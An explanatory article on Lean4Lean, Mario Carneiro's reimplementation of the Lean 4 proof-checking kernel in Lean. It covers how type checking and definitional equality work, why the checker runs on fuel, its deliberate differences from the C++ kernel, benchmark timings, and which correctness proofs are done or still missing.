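# Lean4Lean: Mario Carneiro's Lean kernel written and verified in Lean

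## Lean's kernel and why Carneiro rewrote it

Lean4Lean is a proof checker for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Mario Carneiro, now a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, released the first version in October 2023. Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, a comparatively small program that decides whether the proof is valid. The official kernel is written in C++, and Lean4Lean reimplements it in Lean. Because Lean can also be used to prove theorems about programs, Carneiro has also undertaken the longer task of proving in Lean that the new checker is correct.

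Much depends on the kernel. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics in Lean, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code. Hales also describes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026, for which AI generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. No referee will read that much code, so trusting the proof mostly means trusting the program that checked it.

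### How Lean checks a proof

Lean uses one formal language, a type theory, for both statements and proofs. Every expression has a type. For example, the number 4 has the type of natural numbers. A mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. The statement "A implies B", for example, is the type of functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the type its author gave it, as compilers for ordinary programming languages do with much simpler types.

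Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, or type, and the part after `:=` is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the fact that everything equals itself.

A line like this one leaves out most details, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator fills them in. The elaborator translates what the user wrote into the much plainer core language that the kernel accepts, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter explains. Here it determines that the numerals stand for natural numbers, finds the right definition of addition, and applies reflexivity to the expression 2 + 2. The result is a fully explicit term whose type is 2 + 2 = 2 + 2.

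The kernel now works out the type of that term for itself and compares it with the type in the theorem. One type ends in 2 + 2 and the other in 4, but the kernel accepts the proof if they are definitionally equal, meaning that computation alone turns them into the same thing. Lean defines the natural numbers from zero and a successor operation, and addition follows two rules: a + 0 is a, and a + succ n is succ (a + n). Applying the second rule twice and the first once turns 2 + 2 into succ (succ 2), which is 4. The types therefore match, and Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the record of accepted results. If the user had written 5 instead of 4, the comparison would have failed, regardless of what the elaborator produced.

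The same comparison determines whether the kernel accepts a hundred-page proof. Chris Bailey, who wrote a separate Lean checker in Rust called nanoda, describes it in the handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* as the step where the kernel really tests whether a proof is correct. In long proofs, the term usually comes from tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or build one from a user's hints. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated because they only propose terms, and the kernel rejects any bad term that a faulty tactic produces.

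### What a small kernel protects against

A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. In principle, one such bug is enough to make every statement provable, because in Lean's logic a proof of False (the statement that has no proof) yields a proof of any other statement. Rejecting a valid proof is much less serious, because users see an error message and complain about it. A soundness bug can go unnoticed until someone stumbles on a contradiction or looks for one.

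Lean's defence is to keep its kernel small. Bailey connects this design with what the computer scientist Adam Chlipala calls the de Bruijn criterion, which allows a proof assistant to search for proofs by any means as long as it produces a term in a small language that a small program can check. Lean's kernel infers types, evaluates and compares terms, and checks the definitions of new types. It leaves much else to the elaborator, including unification (solving for the missing parts of an expression) and checking whether recursive functions terminate.

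Users still have to trust other things, including the soundness of the logic and the underlying hardware and operating system, according to a list by Carneiro that Bailey reproduces. Someone also has to read the theorem, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement the author intended (Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*).

Users can also extend Lean with their own programs, which run in the same process as the rest of the system, so a badly behaved one can add a declaration to the environment without the kernel checking it. An external checker, a separate program that rechecks finished proofs outside the normal build, closes this gap. If different people wrote it, it also guards against mistakes in the kernel. Bailey pictures several checkers as overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, where a user who runs them all has to trust only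 that the region where they all overlap contains no soundness bug. How much protection this adds depends on how different the checkers are, which is an awkward question for Lean4Lean.

### From Lean 3 to Lean 4

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the introduction to the Lean Language Reference, the aim from the beginning was to combine strong automation with a kernel small enough for others to reimplement. The name was partly a comment on Coq (now Rocq), an older system with a similar theory, whose more complex kernel had occasionally had soundness bugs. Lean's developers cited its simpler foundation and several external checkers as reasons to expect fewer such bugs.

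For Lean 3 the expectation held up. Daniel Selsam's tc and Gabriel Ebner's trepplein could both recheck Lean 3 proofs, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the C++ kernel during that version's whole release history, as Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, recounts. (An absence of reports is weaker than an absence of bugs, of course, and Lean 3 had nothing like today's volume of proofs or today's motives for attacking it.)

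Lean 4 was close to a rewrite from scratch, mostly in Lean itself. The kernel was one of the few parts that stayed in C++, but the developers extended it, largely for speed:

- **Big-number arithmetic.** The definition of addition counts upwards one successor at a time, which is hopeless for large numbers. The Lean 4 kernel stores numbers compactly and computes sums and products with fast native code. It now relies on that code agreeing with the definition.
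- **Nested inductive types.** An inductive type is one that lists its own constructors, as the natural numbers do with zero and successor. It is nested when a constructor uses the type inside another inductive type, such as a tree that holds a list of trees. Lean 3 translated these into simpler types before the kernel saw them. Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel, where a mistake can cost soundness.
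- **Primitive projections.** These are built-in expressions for taking a field out of a structure, for example the first half of a pair. With them came a new computation rule, eta for structures, by which a structure is definitionally equal to the one rebuilt from its own fields.

Carneiro writes that "some soundness bugs crept in" during this work. The rewrite also changed how programs access Lean's internals, and the Lean 3 checkers no longer applied. So Lean 4 had a more complicated kernel than Lean 3 and, for a while, no other checker to compare it with.

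After hearing de Moura mention independent kernels in a talk, Shanabrook (2023) asked in *Implementing independent kernel*, a thread on Lean's Zulip chat forum, whether any existed for Lean 4. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean 4's main developers, replied that he knew of none, though nanoda might have partial support. Another participant offered a checker in Lean 4 that worked on a modified form of the definitions. Later in September, in Ullrich and Wieser (2023), Ullrich called external checkers "the best defense in depth" and said the developers wanted a variety of them again. Carneiro announced Lean4Lean on 13 October. As far as he knew, it was the first complete Lean 4 kernel other than the original.

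### Carneiro's earlier work

Carneiro was well placed to attempt it. He had worked with proof assistants since 2013, starting with Metamath, whose checker is extremely simple. In 2017, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, he and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib from parts of Lean's core library. In his doctoral work, he introduced Metamath Zero, a minimal proof language designed to "verify the machine code of a proof checker for itself", according to the speaker biography for his workshop keynote *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026). Lean4Lean has a similar goal, but for a system with a far richer logic and far more users.

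The more direct predecessor is Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*. In it he set out to state the rules of Lean's type theory precisely and to show that they cannot prove a contradiction, by building a model of the theory inside ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Carneiro (2024) summarizes the construction in the *Lean4Lean* slides. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes an element of that set. A true proposition becomes a set with exactly one element, which represents all its proofs, and a false one becomes the empty set.

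The difficulty is finding sets large enough to represent Lean's universes. Lean sorts its types into an infinite sequence of universes, each a member of the next, and the set for each must be closed under everything Lean can do with types. For this Carneiro used inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by any set-building operation on smaller sets. Their existence cannot be proved in ZFC, so he added it as an assumption. The theorem is that if a term *e* has type *α*, there is some number *k* such that, given *k* inaccessible cardinals, the set for *e* is an element of the set for *α*. Since the set for False is empty, no term can have that type, so there is no proof of False.

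Conversely, Lean can model ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Lean's theory is thus equiconsistent with ZFC plus the assumption, for every *n*, that *n* inaccessible cardinals exist. This means that if either system is free of contradiction, so is the other, as Carneiro explained on the forum in Huỳnh and Carneiro (2021). Most set theorists would regard the assumption that these cardinals exist as mild. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino have since made the comparison more precise by examining which statements of second-order arithmetic each system can prove.

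This soundness proof is reassuring, but it was done on paper, and Carneiro later found an error in another part of the thesis. It also covered the theory of Lean 3. Nested inductive types and eta for structures change the theory enough that the proof no longer applies directly, although Ullrich's 2023 doctoral thesis covers some of the changes.

A sound type theory is no help if the kernel departs from it. In *Lean4Lean*, the forum thread announcing the project, Carneiro (2023) separated two claims to prove. The first is that everything the kernel accepts is a theorem of Lean's type theory. The second is that the type theory has a model, so False is not among its theorems. The thesis addressed only the second, but Carneiro was more worried about the first because "in a big program there is a lot of room for trivial errors".

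### Testing, reimplementation and proof

In the published paper, Carneiro writes that Lean's designers had seen Rocq's troubles and meant to avoid them, but bugs still got into Lean 4. He concludes that a project needs a process that routinely catches mistakes, because good intentions and a fresh start are not enough. For a proof assistant, he names testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification.

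Lean already has a substantial test suite, but Carneiro thinks testing is best at finding frequent mistakes of low impact. Soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of, which is why those cases are both untested and handled wrongly. Running the kernel over Mathlib is an excellent test of whether it accepts valid proofs but a poor test of whether it rejects invalid ones, because Mathlib consists of proofs by people who were trying to be correct. Randomly generated inputs would reach stranger cases, but testers would need a way to determine the right answers. A second kernel can help, and Carneiro's slides suggest running both kernels on the same generated inputs and looking for disagreements.

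The paper presents the reimplementation as its main contribution. But Carneiro announced Lean4Lean as a "direct port of the C++ code", and the project description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, calls it "not really an independent implementation". A port will expose errors that occur in only one of the two programs, but it can easily carry over a mistake in the reasoning behind both.

Formal verification is the largest and least finished of the three undertakings. It requires defining Lean's typing rules in Lean, proving theorems about them, and then proving that the checker's functions follow the rules. Carneiro says that he wants to validate Lean as it exists, including features that make the proofs harder, and that he is not currently recommending changes to the rules.

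This third aim largely explains the choice of language. Unlike Rust and Scala, the languages of nanoda and trepplein, Lean is designed for proving theorems about its own programs. A checker in Rust or Scala would have been more independent because it need not share Lean's code, and both languages have mature compilers. Carneiro also wanted Lean users to be able to inspect and reuse the kernel, as they already can with the elaborator, which is written in Lean. This seems to have worked. His slides mention two early projects that built on Lean4Lean, David Renshaw's visualization of how the kernel computes and Rishikesh Vaishnav's Lean4Less, and he says people find Lean code much less frightening to experiment with than C++. A Lean kernel could also, in time, replace the C++ one and bring Lean closer to being written entirely in itself.

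The drawback of writing the kernel in Lean is that anyone running Lean4Lean also relies on Lean's own compiler and on some data structures that Lean4Lean shares with the official kernel. Carneiro acknowledges that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker. I would go further and say that Rust was the better choice on independence alone, and that the case for Lean depends on how much of the verification gets done.

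### From "towards" to "verifying"

The paper's subtitle changed as that verification progressed. Carneiro (2024) posted the first version of *Lean4Lean* on 21 March 2024 with the subtitle "Towards a formalized metatheory for the Lean theorem prover", where metatheory means theorems about the type theory itself, such as its consistency. The abstract referred to "some initial steps", and the passage on the three protections had not yet been added. The revision of 3 December 2024 was subtitled "Towards a Verified Typechecker for Lean, in Lean", which moved the emphasis from the theory to the program.

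The published version, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026), drops "towards" from its subtitle, which is now "Verifying a Typechecker for Lean, in Lean". It came out in the proceedings of TYPES 2025, a conference on type theory. By then nanoda and other checkers had appeared, and a footnote qualifies the claim to be the first complete alternative to the C++ kernel. The abstract now reports a correctness proof for "parts of the kernel" and one soundness bug that Carneiro found through the work and Lean's developers have fixed.

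## How the checker works and how fast it checks Mathlib

When Lean builds a library, it saves each compiled module in an .olean file. Lean4Lean works from these files, so it never has to deal with the source text or the tactics. To recheck all of Mathlib, a user runs one command in Mathlib's own directory:

```
lake env lean4lean --fresh Mathlib
```

An .olean file contains a list of declarations (definitions, theorems, axioms and so on) in no particular order. Lean4Lean sorts them so that each one comes after everything it depends on, then passes them one at a time to `addDecl`, which takes the current environment and a new declaration and returns either the environment with that declaration added or an error. Lean has a function with the same interface that calls the C++ kernel, so Carneiro's version can replace it without changes to the surrounding program.

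The `--fresh` flag makes the program recheck a module and everything it imports, on a single thread. Without the flag, it checks only the named module and assumes that the imports are correct. If the user names no module, it checks every module it can find, several at a time. Carneiro considers the mode without `--fresh` a better test of Lean4Lean itself, because it compares the expressions Lean4Lean produces with those the C++ kernel generated during the original build. According to Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* page, the `--compare` flag helps find slow spots by also timing the C++ kernel on any declaration that takes more than a second.

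### Inferring a type

Four functions form the core of the checker:

- `inferType` works out the type of a term. It can check the term fully, or skip some checks if the caller already knows that the term is well-typed.
- `whnf` computes a term just far enough to show its outermost constructor. The result is the term's weak head normal form, or WHNF.
- `whnfCore` does the same but leaves definitions folded.
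- `isDefEqCore` tests whether two terms are definitionally equal.

Take the function `fun x : Nat => x`, which returns its argument unchanged. Inside the kernel the name `x` plays no role. Lean refers to a bound variable by a number that counts outwards from where the variable occurs, so the body of this function is simply variable 0. The checker finds the type as follows:

1. `inferType` recognizes a function and passes it to a helper, `inferLambda`.
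2. The helper infers the type of `Nat`, which is `Type`, and confirms that this is a universe. `Nat` is therefore a legitimate type for an argument.
3. It creates a fresh variable, say `a`, and records that `a` has type `Nat`.
4. It replaces variable 0 in the body with `a`, asks for the type of `a`, and gets `Nat` from the record.
5. It puts the argument back in front of the result, which gives `∀ a : Nat, Nat`. Lean prints this as `Nat → Nat`.

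If the body is itself a function, the helper collects all the arguments and then substitutes them together. Each substitution goes through the whole body, so substituting one argument at a time would take time quadratic in the number of arguments. The C++ kernel has the same optimization. Carneiro prints the C++ and Lean versions of `inferLambda` side by side, and they do essentially the same things in the same order, except that the C++ version uses a loop where the Lean version uses a recursive function.

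For an application `f a`, the checker infers the type of `f` and, if necessary, reduces that type to a function type. It then infers the type of `a` and tests whether that type is definitionally equal to the one `f` expects.

### Computing and comparing terms

`whnf` is lazy. To compute `f a`, it computes `f` first, and if the result is a function, it substitutes `a` into the body without computing `a`. It replaces a definition with its body only when it has to. But for 15 built-in functions on natural numbers, including addition and division, the checker computes the arguments first, and if they are numerals, it calculates the answer directly.

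Comparing two terms is harder, because the typing rules determine which terms are equal but not how to find out. Carneiro describes the worst-case cost as "galactically large", so the checker depends on heuristics that work well for proofs people actually write. Given two terms, it goes roughly in this order:

1. It accepts them if they are the same object in memory, or if an earlier comparison has already shown them to be equal.
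2. If both are functions, function types, universes or literals, it compares them part by part.
3. If one is the Boolean value `true`, it checks whether the other computes to `true`. This speeds up proofs by reflection, which work by running a decision procedure inside the kernel.
4. It simplifies both terms, but puts only limited effort into projections.
5. It applies proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. If the terms are proofs and the propositions they prove are definitionally equal, it accepts them without looking inside.
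6. If both terms apply definitions, it first tries to match the definitions and their arguments as they stand. If that fails, it unfolds one side and continues. It chooses the side by height, a measure of how many layers of other definitions a definition rests on.
7. It accepts identical variables, the same constant at equal universe levels, and the same field of two equal structures.
8. It simplifies both terms again, this time computing projections fully, and compares any applications piece by piece.
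9. It tries the eta rules. A function `f` equals `fun x => f x`, a structure equals the one rebuilt from its fields, and any two elements of a structure type without fields are equal.
10. If nothing has worked, it reports failure.

The lazy unfolding in step 6 can save a lot of work. Suppose `double n` is defined as `n + n`, and the checker has to compare the two. Unfolding `double` makes them identical, whereas unfolding `+` replaces it with the definition of addition, which the checker would then have to work through.

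The procedure is incomplete, so it can fail even when two terms are definitionally equal. Lean can therefore reject a proof that its own typing rules allow, but this is not a soundness bug.

Some of these heuristics are hard to explain, even for someone who has reimplemented them. In November 2023 Siddhartha Gadgil was porting the older checker trepplein to Lean 4, and his program was crashing on one very large definition, so he asked about the flag that limits work on projections. Carneiro replied that he had little insight into how and why the code passes such flags around, but that Gadgil should probably copy them.

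### Why the checker runs on fuel

The four core functions depend on one another. For example, `inferType` uses `isDefEqCore` to compare argument types, and `isDefEqCore` uses `inferType` to check whether two terms are proofs. This is ordinary in C++ but causes trouble in Lean, which handles large groups of mutually recursive definitions poorly. Theorems about such a group have to be mutual as well. Lean also requires evidence that a recursive function terminates. Marking the function `partial` avoids this requirement, but Lean then treats the function as opaque, so nobody can prove it correct.

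Carneiro gets around this by passing the functions in as data. A record named `Methods` has a field for each of the four, and the rest of the kernel runs in a setting, `RecM`, where any function can read the record. When `inferLambda` needs the type of a function body, it calls the `inferType` stored in the record, so no function has to refer to one defined after it. Carneiro found by computer search that these four functions are enough to break every cycle except those where a function calls itself directly.

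Each function in the record needs a record of its own, so the program builds the records in levels. At level 0, all four functions return a "deep recursion" error. At each higher level, they run the real code, using the record from the level below. The checker starts at level 1000, so it can nest calls through the record 1000 deep before giving up. This number is called fuel. Functions that work through a term from the outside in use no fuel, so a term's size alone is not a problem. Carneiro chose 1000 "somewhat arbitrarily" in 2023, and it has been enough for all of Mathlib.

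A proof that the checker always terminates would be more satisfying, but there are two obstacles. One is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. For type theories like Lean's, proving termination generally takes assumptions about as strong as proving consistency does, so Lean probably cannot prove that the checker terminates.

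The other obstacle is that Lean's computation does not always terminate. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand published a counterexample for theories of this kind in 2020, and Carneiro adapts it to Lean. Let T be the proposition that every proposition implies itself. A proof of T is a function that takes any proposition, together with a proof of it, and returns a proof of it. Since T covers every proposition, it also covers T → T. Now define two terms:

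- δ takes a proof z of T and returns `z (T → T) id z`, where `id` is the identity function. So δ is a proof of T → T.
- ω is a roundabout proof of T. Given a proposition A and a proof of it, ω observes that A and T → T are both true. One of Lean's axioms makes equivalent propositions equal, so ω can convert δ into a proof of A.

Apply ω to the proposition T → T itself. The conversion now goes from T → T to T → T, and because all proofs of an equation are equal, the kernel may treat it as trivial and drop it. Only δ remains, and the computation goes in a circle:

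```
ω (T → T) id ω   ⇝   δ ω   ⇝   ω (T → T) id ω   ⇝   …
```

The kernel seldom computes proofs, but Carneiro gives an example in which it must follow this loop to check that a certain number equals 1. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because the consistency argument in his thesis doesn't rely on termination. But no one can prove that the checker terminates unless it has some cutoff. Lean's official kernel already has time and depth limits in many places so that users don't wait forever, so Carneiro could add such a cutoff, known as fuel, without changing the checker's behaviour much.

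### Generating recursors

When a user declares an inductive type, the kernel has to check the declaration and generate new constants. The most important is the recursor, which expresses recursion and induction over the type. For example, the recursor for natural numbers takes a result for zero and a rule for getting from the result for n to the result for n + 1.

Unlike Lean, Rocq has recursive functions and pattern matching in its core language, so its kernel needs a "guard checker" to reject recursion that might not terminate. The guard checker has caused soundness bugs. Lean's kernel doesn't need one, but it has to generate the recursors correctly, which gets complicated when types refer to one another.

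Consider the usual mutual definition of even and odd numbers. Zero is even, the successor of an odd number is even, and the successor of an even number is odd. To prove a property P of all even numbers by induction, one also needs a property Q of the odd numbers in between. Lean4Lean therefore generates two recursors, `Even.rec` and `Odd.rec`, which both take P and Q and the same three cases:

- *z* proves P for 0.
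- *s* gets from Q for an odd number n to P for n + 1.
- *t* gets from P for an even number n to Q for n + 1.

Each constructor also gets a computation rule. With the shared arguments left out, the rules are:

```
Even.rec zero       ≡  z
Even.rec (succ h)   ≡  s n h (Odd.rec h)
Odd.rec  (succ' h)  ≡  t n h (Even.rec h)
```

Here *h* is the evidence that the smaller number n is odd or even. To prove P for 2, `Even.rec` applies *s* to the result for 1. `Odd.rec` gets that result by applying *t* to the result for 0, which is *z*.

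Lean4Lean checks nested types by translating them into mutual ones. Suppose a tree is a list of smaller trees. Lean4Lean makes a temporary copy of the list type that can hold only these trees, so that trees and tree lists form a mutual pair like `Even` and `Odd`. It checks the pair, generates the recursors, and then replaces the copy with the ordinary list type. Each recursor has one property for trees and another for lists of trees, with separate cases for a tree, an empty list and a nonempty list. Lean 3's version of this translation was slow and could not handle every nested definition.

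Lean4Lean implements all of this, although Carneiro has yet to specify in the formal theory which recursors an inductive definition should produce.

### Deliberate differences from the C++ kernel

The repository's `divergences.md` file lists Lean4Lean's intentional differences from the official kernel. Two differences that Carneiro discusses in the paper affect soundness.

The first concerns built-in arithmetic. Both kernels use fast native code to evaluate `Nat.add` on numerals, as in 2 + 2, but only Lean4Lean checks that `Nat.add` really is addition. It verifies that any definition with that name obeys the two rules of addition, for zero and for a successor. By induction, the definition must then agree with the native code on every pair of numerals. Carneiro considers the missing check in the C++ kernel "technically unsound", but to exploit it an attacker would have to replace Lean's prelude,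 the file with its most basic definitions, which Lean does not support.

The extra checks make Lean4Lean sensitive to the version of Lean, according to the *Checker "lean4lean"* page of the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests and times Lean checkers. The Arena's founder, Breitner (2026), reported in *Lean Kernel Arena* that Lean4Lean began to have trouble with some tests after he updated them. He expected this to last until Lean4Lean caught up with the new Lean release.

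The other difference is that Lean4Lean does not support `reduceBool`, which lets the official kernel compile a Boolean definition, run it, and accept the answer as a fact. This makes very large calculations feasible, but as Bailey explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, proofs that use it depend on Lean's compiler, while ordinary proofs do not. Programmers can also tell the compiler to use a different implementation of a function, and nothing guarantees that it matches the original. Carneiro calls the feature "unsound by design".

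Supporting `reduceBool` properly would require an interpreter for compiled Lean code, itself written in Lean. Breitner asked in 2023 whether Lean4Lean could instead evaluate the definition by ordinary computation. Carneiro answered that it could, but the computation would often get stuck on functions that exist only in compiled form, and might need enormous amounts of time or memory. Mathlib doesn't use `reduceBool`, so Lean4Lean doesn't need to support it to check the library.

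### Speed

In October 2023, a week after its announcement, Lean4Lean checked the Lean package in 21 seconds, compared with 15 for the C++ kernel. But when a colleague, Morrison, first tried it on Mathlib, it was still running after eight hours, and a later attempt lasted nine. Carneiro traced the slowness to performance bugs, including one in caching. Lean4Lean had needed at least five minutes for a single lemma in algebraic topology that the C++ kernel checked in 9.4 seconds. Once these bugs were fixed, Morrison's run on Mathlib took 31.5 minutes, compared with about 21 for the C++ kernel.

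Only about 50 declarations in Mathlib took longer than a second to check. Many came from category theory and algebra, where just stating a goal can require difficult comparisons between types. Almost none were long tactic proofs, which are slow to elaborate but produce terms that the kernel can check easily.

The paper's benchmark compares Lean4Lean with lean4checker, a tool that performs the same steps but sends each declaration to the C++ kernel. Carneiro ran both on the same revision of Mathlib, using a single thread of an Intel i7-1255U laptop processor.

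| Library | C++ kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 37.01 s | 44.61 s | 1.21 |
| Batteries (extended standard library) | 32.49 s | 45.74 s | 1.40 |
| Mathlib with Batteries and Lean | 44.54 min | 58.79 min | 1.32 |

Carneiro attributes the gap mainly to Lean's compiler and the way Lean represents data, and he does not expect Lean4Lean to get faster until the compiler improves. The correctness proofs are separate from the program, so they need not slow it down. The September 2025 version of the paper already contained these figures.

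The Lean Kernel Arena has more recent measurements. It gives every checker the same exported proofs and counts the processor instructions each one executes, which it converts into time at a fixed rate. In late November 2026 the results were:

| Library | C++ kernel (Lean 4.35.0) | Lean4Lean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init (Lean's core library) | 66.9 s | 94.5 s | +41% |
| Std (standard library) | 1.85 min | 2.53 min | +37% |
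| Cedar (an access-policy language) | 2.45 min | 3.27 min | +33% |
| CSLib (computer science) | 9.43 min | 13.7 min | +45% |
| Mathlib | 33.7 min | 40.3 min | +20% |

The smaller gap on Mathlib is not good evidence that Lean4Lean has improved since the paper, because the Lean version, the library and the method of measurement have all changed. The official kernel is also getting faster. A development version from mid-November checks Mathlib in 27.3 minutes, and Lean4Lean takes 48% longer. Lean4Lean and the 4.35.0 kernel both use 9.9 GB of memory.

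Other results in the Arena suggest that the compiler only partly explains Lean4Lean's speed. Nanoda checks Mathlib in 16 minutes, less than half the time taken by the C++ kernel whose design Lean4Lean copies. Bailey credits simpler data structures and memory management, which are possible because nanoda has only one job. The fastest checker, nano-lean, also written in Rust, takes 63 seconds. Even with a perfect Lean compiler, Lean4Lean would still have a slower design than these two checkers. Con-leche, a newer checker written in Lean, is already faster than the C++ kernel.

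Lean4Lean does worse on some of the Arena's artificial stress tests. On one that involves an argument the computation never uses, it takes 11.5 seconds, 79 times as long as the official kernel. Carneiro aims only to handle real projects at reasonable speed, so this slowness matters less than the seven valid tests, out of 150, that Lean4Lean rejects. One of them, `navier-stokes-euler`, is a 1.5 GB file of proofs that the official kernel accepts after 11 minutes. Lean4Lean rejects the other six within about a second, including several that take the official kernel 14 seconds or more. Running out of fuel would explain these quick rejections. If that is the cause, the limit of 1000 is enough for Mathlib but too low for some other valid proofs.

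## What has been proved, and the bugs the work exposed

Carneiro wants to prove that whenever the checker gives a term a type, the term has that type under Lean's typing rules. The proof has three layers. The first defines the typing rules. The second translates the kernel's expressions into the simpler ones used in the rules. The third shows, function by function, that the checker's results are correct under those rules. In early 2025 Carneiro wrote that work on the third layer had "yet to properly begin". By the time the paper was published, he had verified the main body of the checker, though with some serious gaps.

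### The typing rules

The rules apply to a type of expressions called `VExpr`, which has only six forms: variables, universes, constants, applications, functions and function types. They define a single relation:

```
Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α
```

The judgment Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α means that e and e′ are definitionally equal terms of type α, where the context Γ lists the variables in scope and their types. The statement that e has type α, written Γ ⊢ e : α, is short for Γ ⊢ e ≡ e : α. In Carneiro's thesis, typing and equality were two relations, each defined in terms of the other. He found the basic properties easier to prove for the combined relation.

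Some typical rules, in simplified form:

- If f has type ∀x : α. β and a has type α, then f a has type β, with a in place of x.
- If e has type α, and α and β are definitionally equal, then e also has type β. The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 depends on this rule.
- If h and h′ both prove the proposition p, they are definitionally equal.

Another rule admits extra equations from the environment, such as the computation rules for recursors and the equation between a defined name and its body. An arbitrary equation could make the theory inconsistent, so each theorem about the rules needs an explicit condition on which equations are allowed. Carneiro has not yet determined which equations an inductive type may add, and he calls this the largest remaining piece of work on the theory.

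### From Expr to VExpr

The running kernel uses Lean's own expression type, `Expr`, which has twelve forms. The relation `TrExpr`, written e ▷ e′, means that the `VExpr` e′ is a well-typed translation of the `Expr` e. An `Expr` is therefore well-typed exactly when it has such a translation.

Most of the extra forms are easy to translate. The kernel stores the numeral 4 compactly, and its translation applies the successor function to zero four times. The translation of a large number would be enormous, but it exists only in the proof and no program computes it. A string becomes a list of characters, and a local definition disappears once its value replaces its name.

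Projections are the hardest to translate. Their translation uses the structure's recursor, and writing the recursor term requires knowing the structure's type. Translation therefore depends on typing, and one `Expr` can have several translations that are definitionally equal but not identical, which is why `TrExpr` is a relation and not a function.

### What the specifications guarantee

The specifications of the two most important functions are, slightly simplified:

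```
If  inferType e  returns τ,
then  e ▷ e′,  τ ▷ τ′  and  Γ ⊢ e′ : τ′   for some e′ and τ′.

If  e₁ ▷ e₁′,  e₂ ▷ e₂′  and  isDefEqCore e₁ e₂  returns true,
then  Γ ⊢ e₁′ ≡ e₂′.
```

When `inferType` returns a type, the term has that type. If the caller tells `inferType` to skip some checks, this guarantee holds only for terms that are already well-typed. When `isDefEqCore` returns true for two well-typed terms, they are definitionally equal. The specifications of `whnf` and `whnfCore` require the computed term to be definitionally equal to the original.

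The specifications guarantee nothing when `isDefEqCore` returns false, or when any of the functions reports an error or runs out of fuel. A checker that rejected every proof would meet them. The specifications are still enough for soundness. Carneiro does not attempt to prove that the kernel accepts everything it should. Such a guarantee is impossible in general because Lean's typing relation is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every term.

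The proof is by induction on the fuel that stops the checker from running forever. With no fuel, all four core functions return an error, so they trivially meet their specifications. Carneiro then shows that if the functions meet their specifications at one level of fuel, they also meet them at the next. They therefore meet them at every level, including 1000.

The proof also has to account for the checker's caches and its counter for naming fresh variables. Carneiro pairs every stored `Expr` with a `VExpr` translation and shows that the counter only grows, so a new variable can't have the name of an old one.

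### What is proved and what is missing

Carneiro has proved that the typing rules have several properties expected of any such theory. Weakening means that a judgment stays true when variables it does not use are added to the context. Substitution means that a judgment stays true when a variable is replaced throughout with a term of the same type. He has also proved that if e has type α in a well-formed context, then α is a legitimate type.

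Carneiro reports that the program's four core functions satisfy their specifications, except in the unfinished areas below. The result assumes a fixed environment whose contents are already correct.

Carneiro considers the lack of a proof for `addDecl` the most significant gap, because nobody can use the kernel without that function. Checking a library means calling `addDecl` many thousands of times, and there is no proof yet that the environment stays correct throughout.

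The proof also leaves out inductive types and primitive projections. The natural numbers and equality are both inductive types, so the verified part does not yet fully cover even 2 + 2 = 4. Carneiro has to specify which recursors are correct before he can verify the code for them. In the preprint, he says he would like a specification that allows several ways of generating recursors and doesn't just copy the order in which the current algorithm visits nested types. The omission has already mattered. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a soundness bug in the official kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which also affected Lean4Lean, according to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*.

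The remaining gaps are in the theory. Carneiro can state the following properties but not prove them:

| Conjecture | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unique typing | If e has types α and β, then α and β are definitionally equal |
| Definitional inversion | Equal universes have equal levels, equal function types have equal parts, and no universe equals a function type |
| Strengthening | An equality between two terms still holds after removing variables that neither term mentions |

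The checker relies on these all the time. Suppose it finds that a equals b and b equals c, and concludes that a equals c. The transitivity rule requires both equalities to hold at the same type, which the checker doesn't track. Unique typing justifies the conclusion because any two types of b must be equal. When the MetaRocq project tried to prove strengthening for Rocq, a property just as easy to take for granted, it exposed a bug in Rocq.

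Carneiro marked unique typing with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so that he could move on to verifying the program. Lean has checked every other step in the verification of the main body, but parts of that verification would fail if unique typing turned out to be false.

### The error in the 2019 thesis

Carneiro presented unique typing and definitional inversion as theorems in his thesis. When he tried to formalize the proof, he found a mistake in it, so both became conjectures.

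The difficulty is that typing and definitional equality depend on each other. A term of one type also has every definitionally equal type, and two terms can be equal because they prove the same proposition, which is a fact about their types. To avoid circular reasoning, the thesis sorted typing derivations into numbered levels and argued by induction on the level.

The argument needs substitution to respect the levels. If a term e containing the variable x has a derivation at level i, and the term replacing x has one at level j, then the result must have one at level max(i, j). But it is only guaranteed to have one at level i + j. When both levels are 1, for example, the proof needs a derivation at level 1 but gets one at level 2, so the induction fails.

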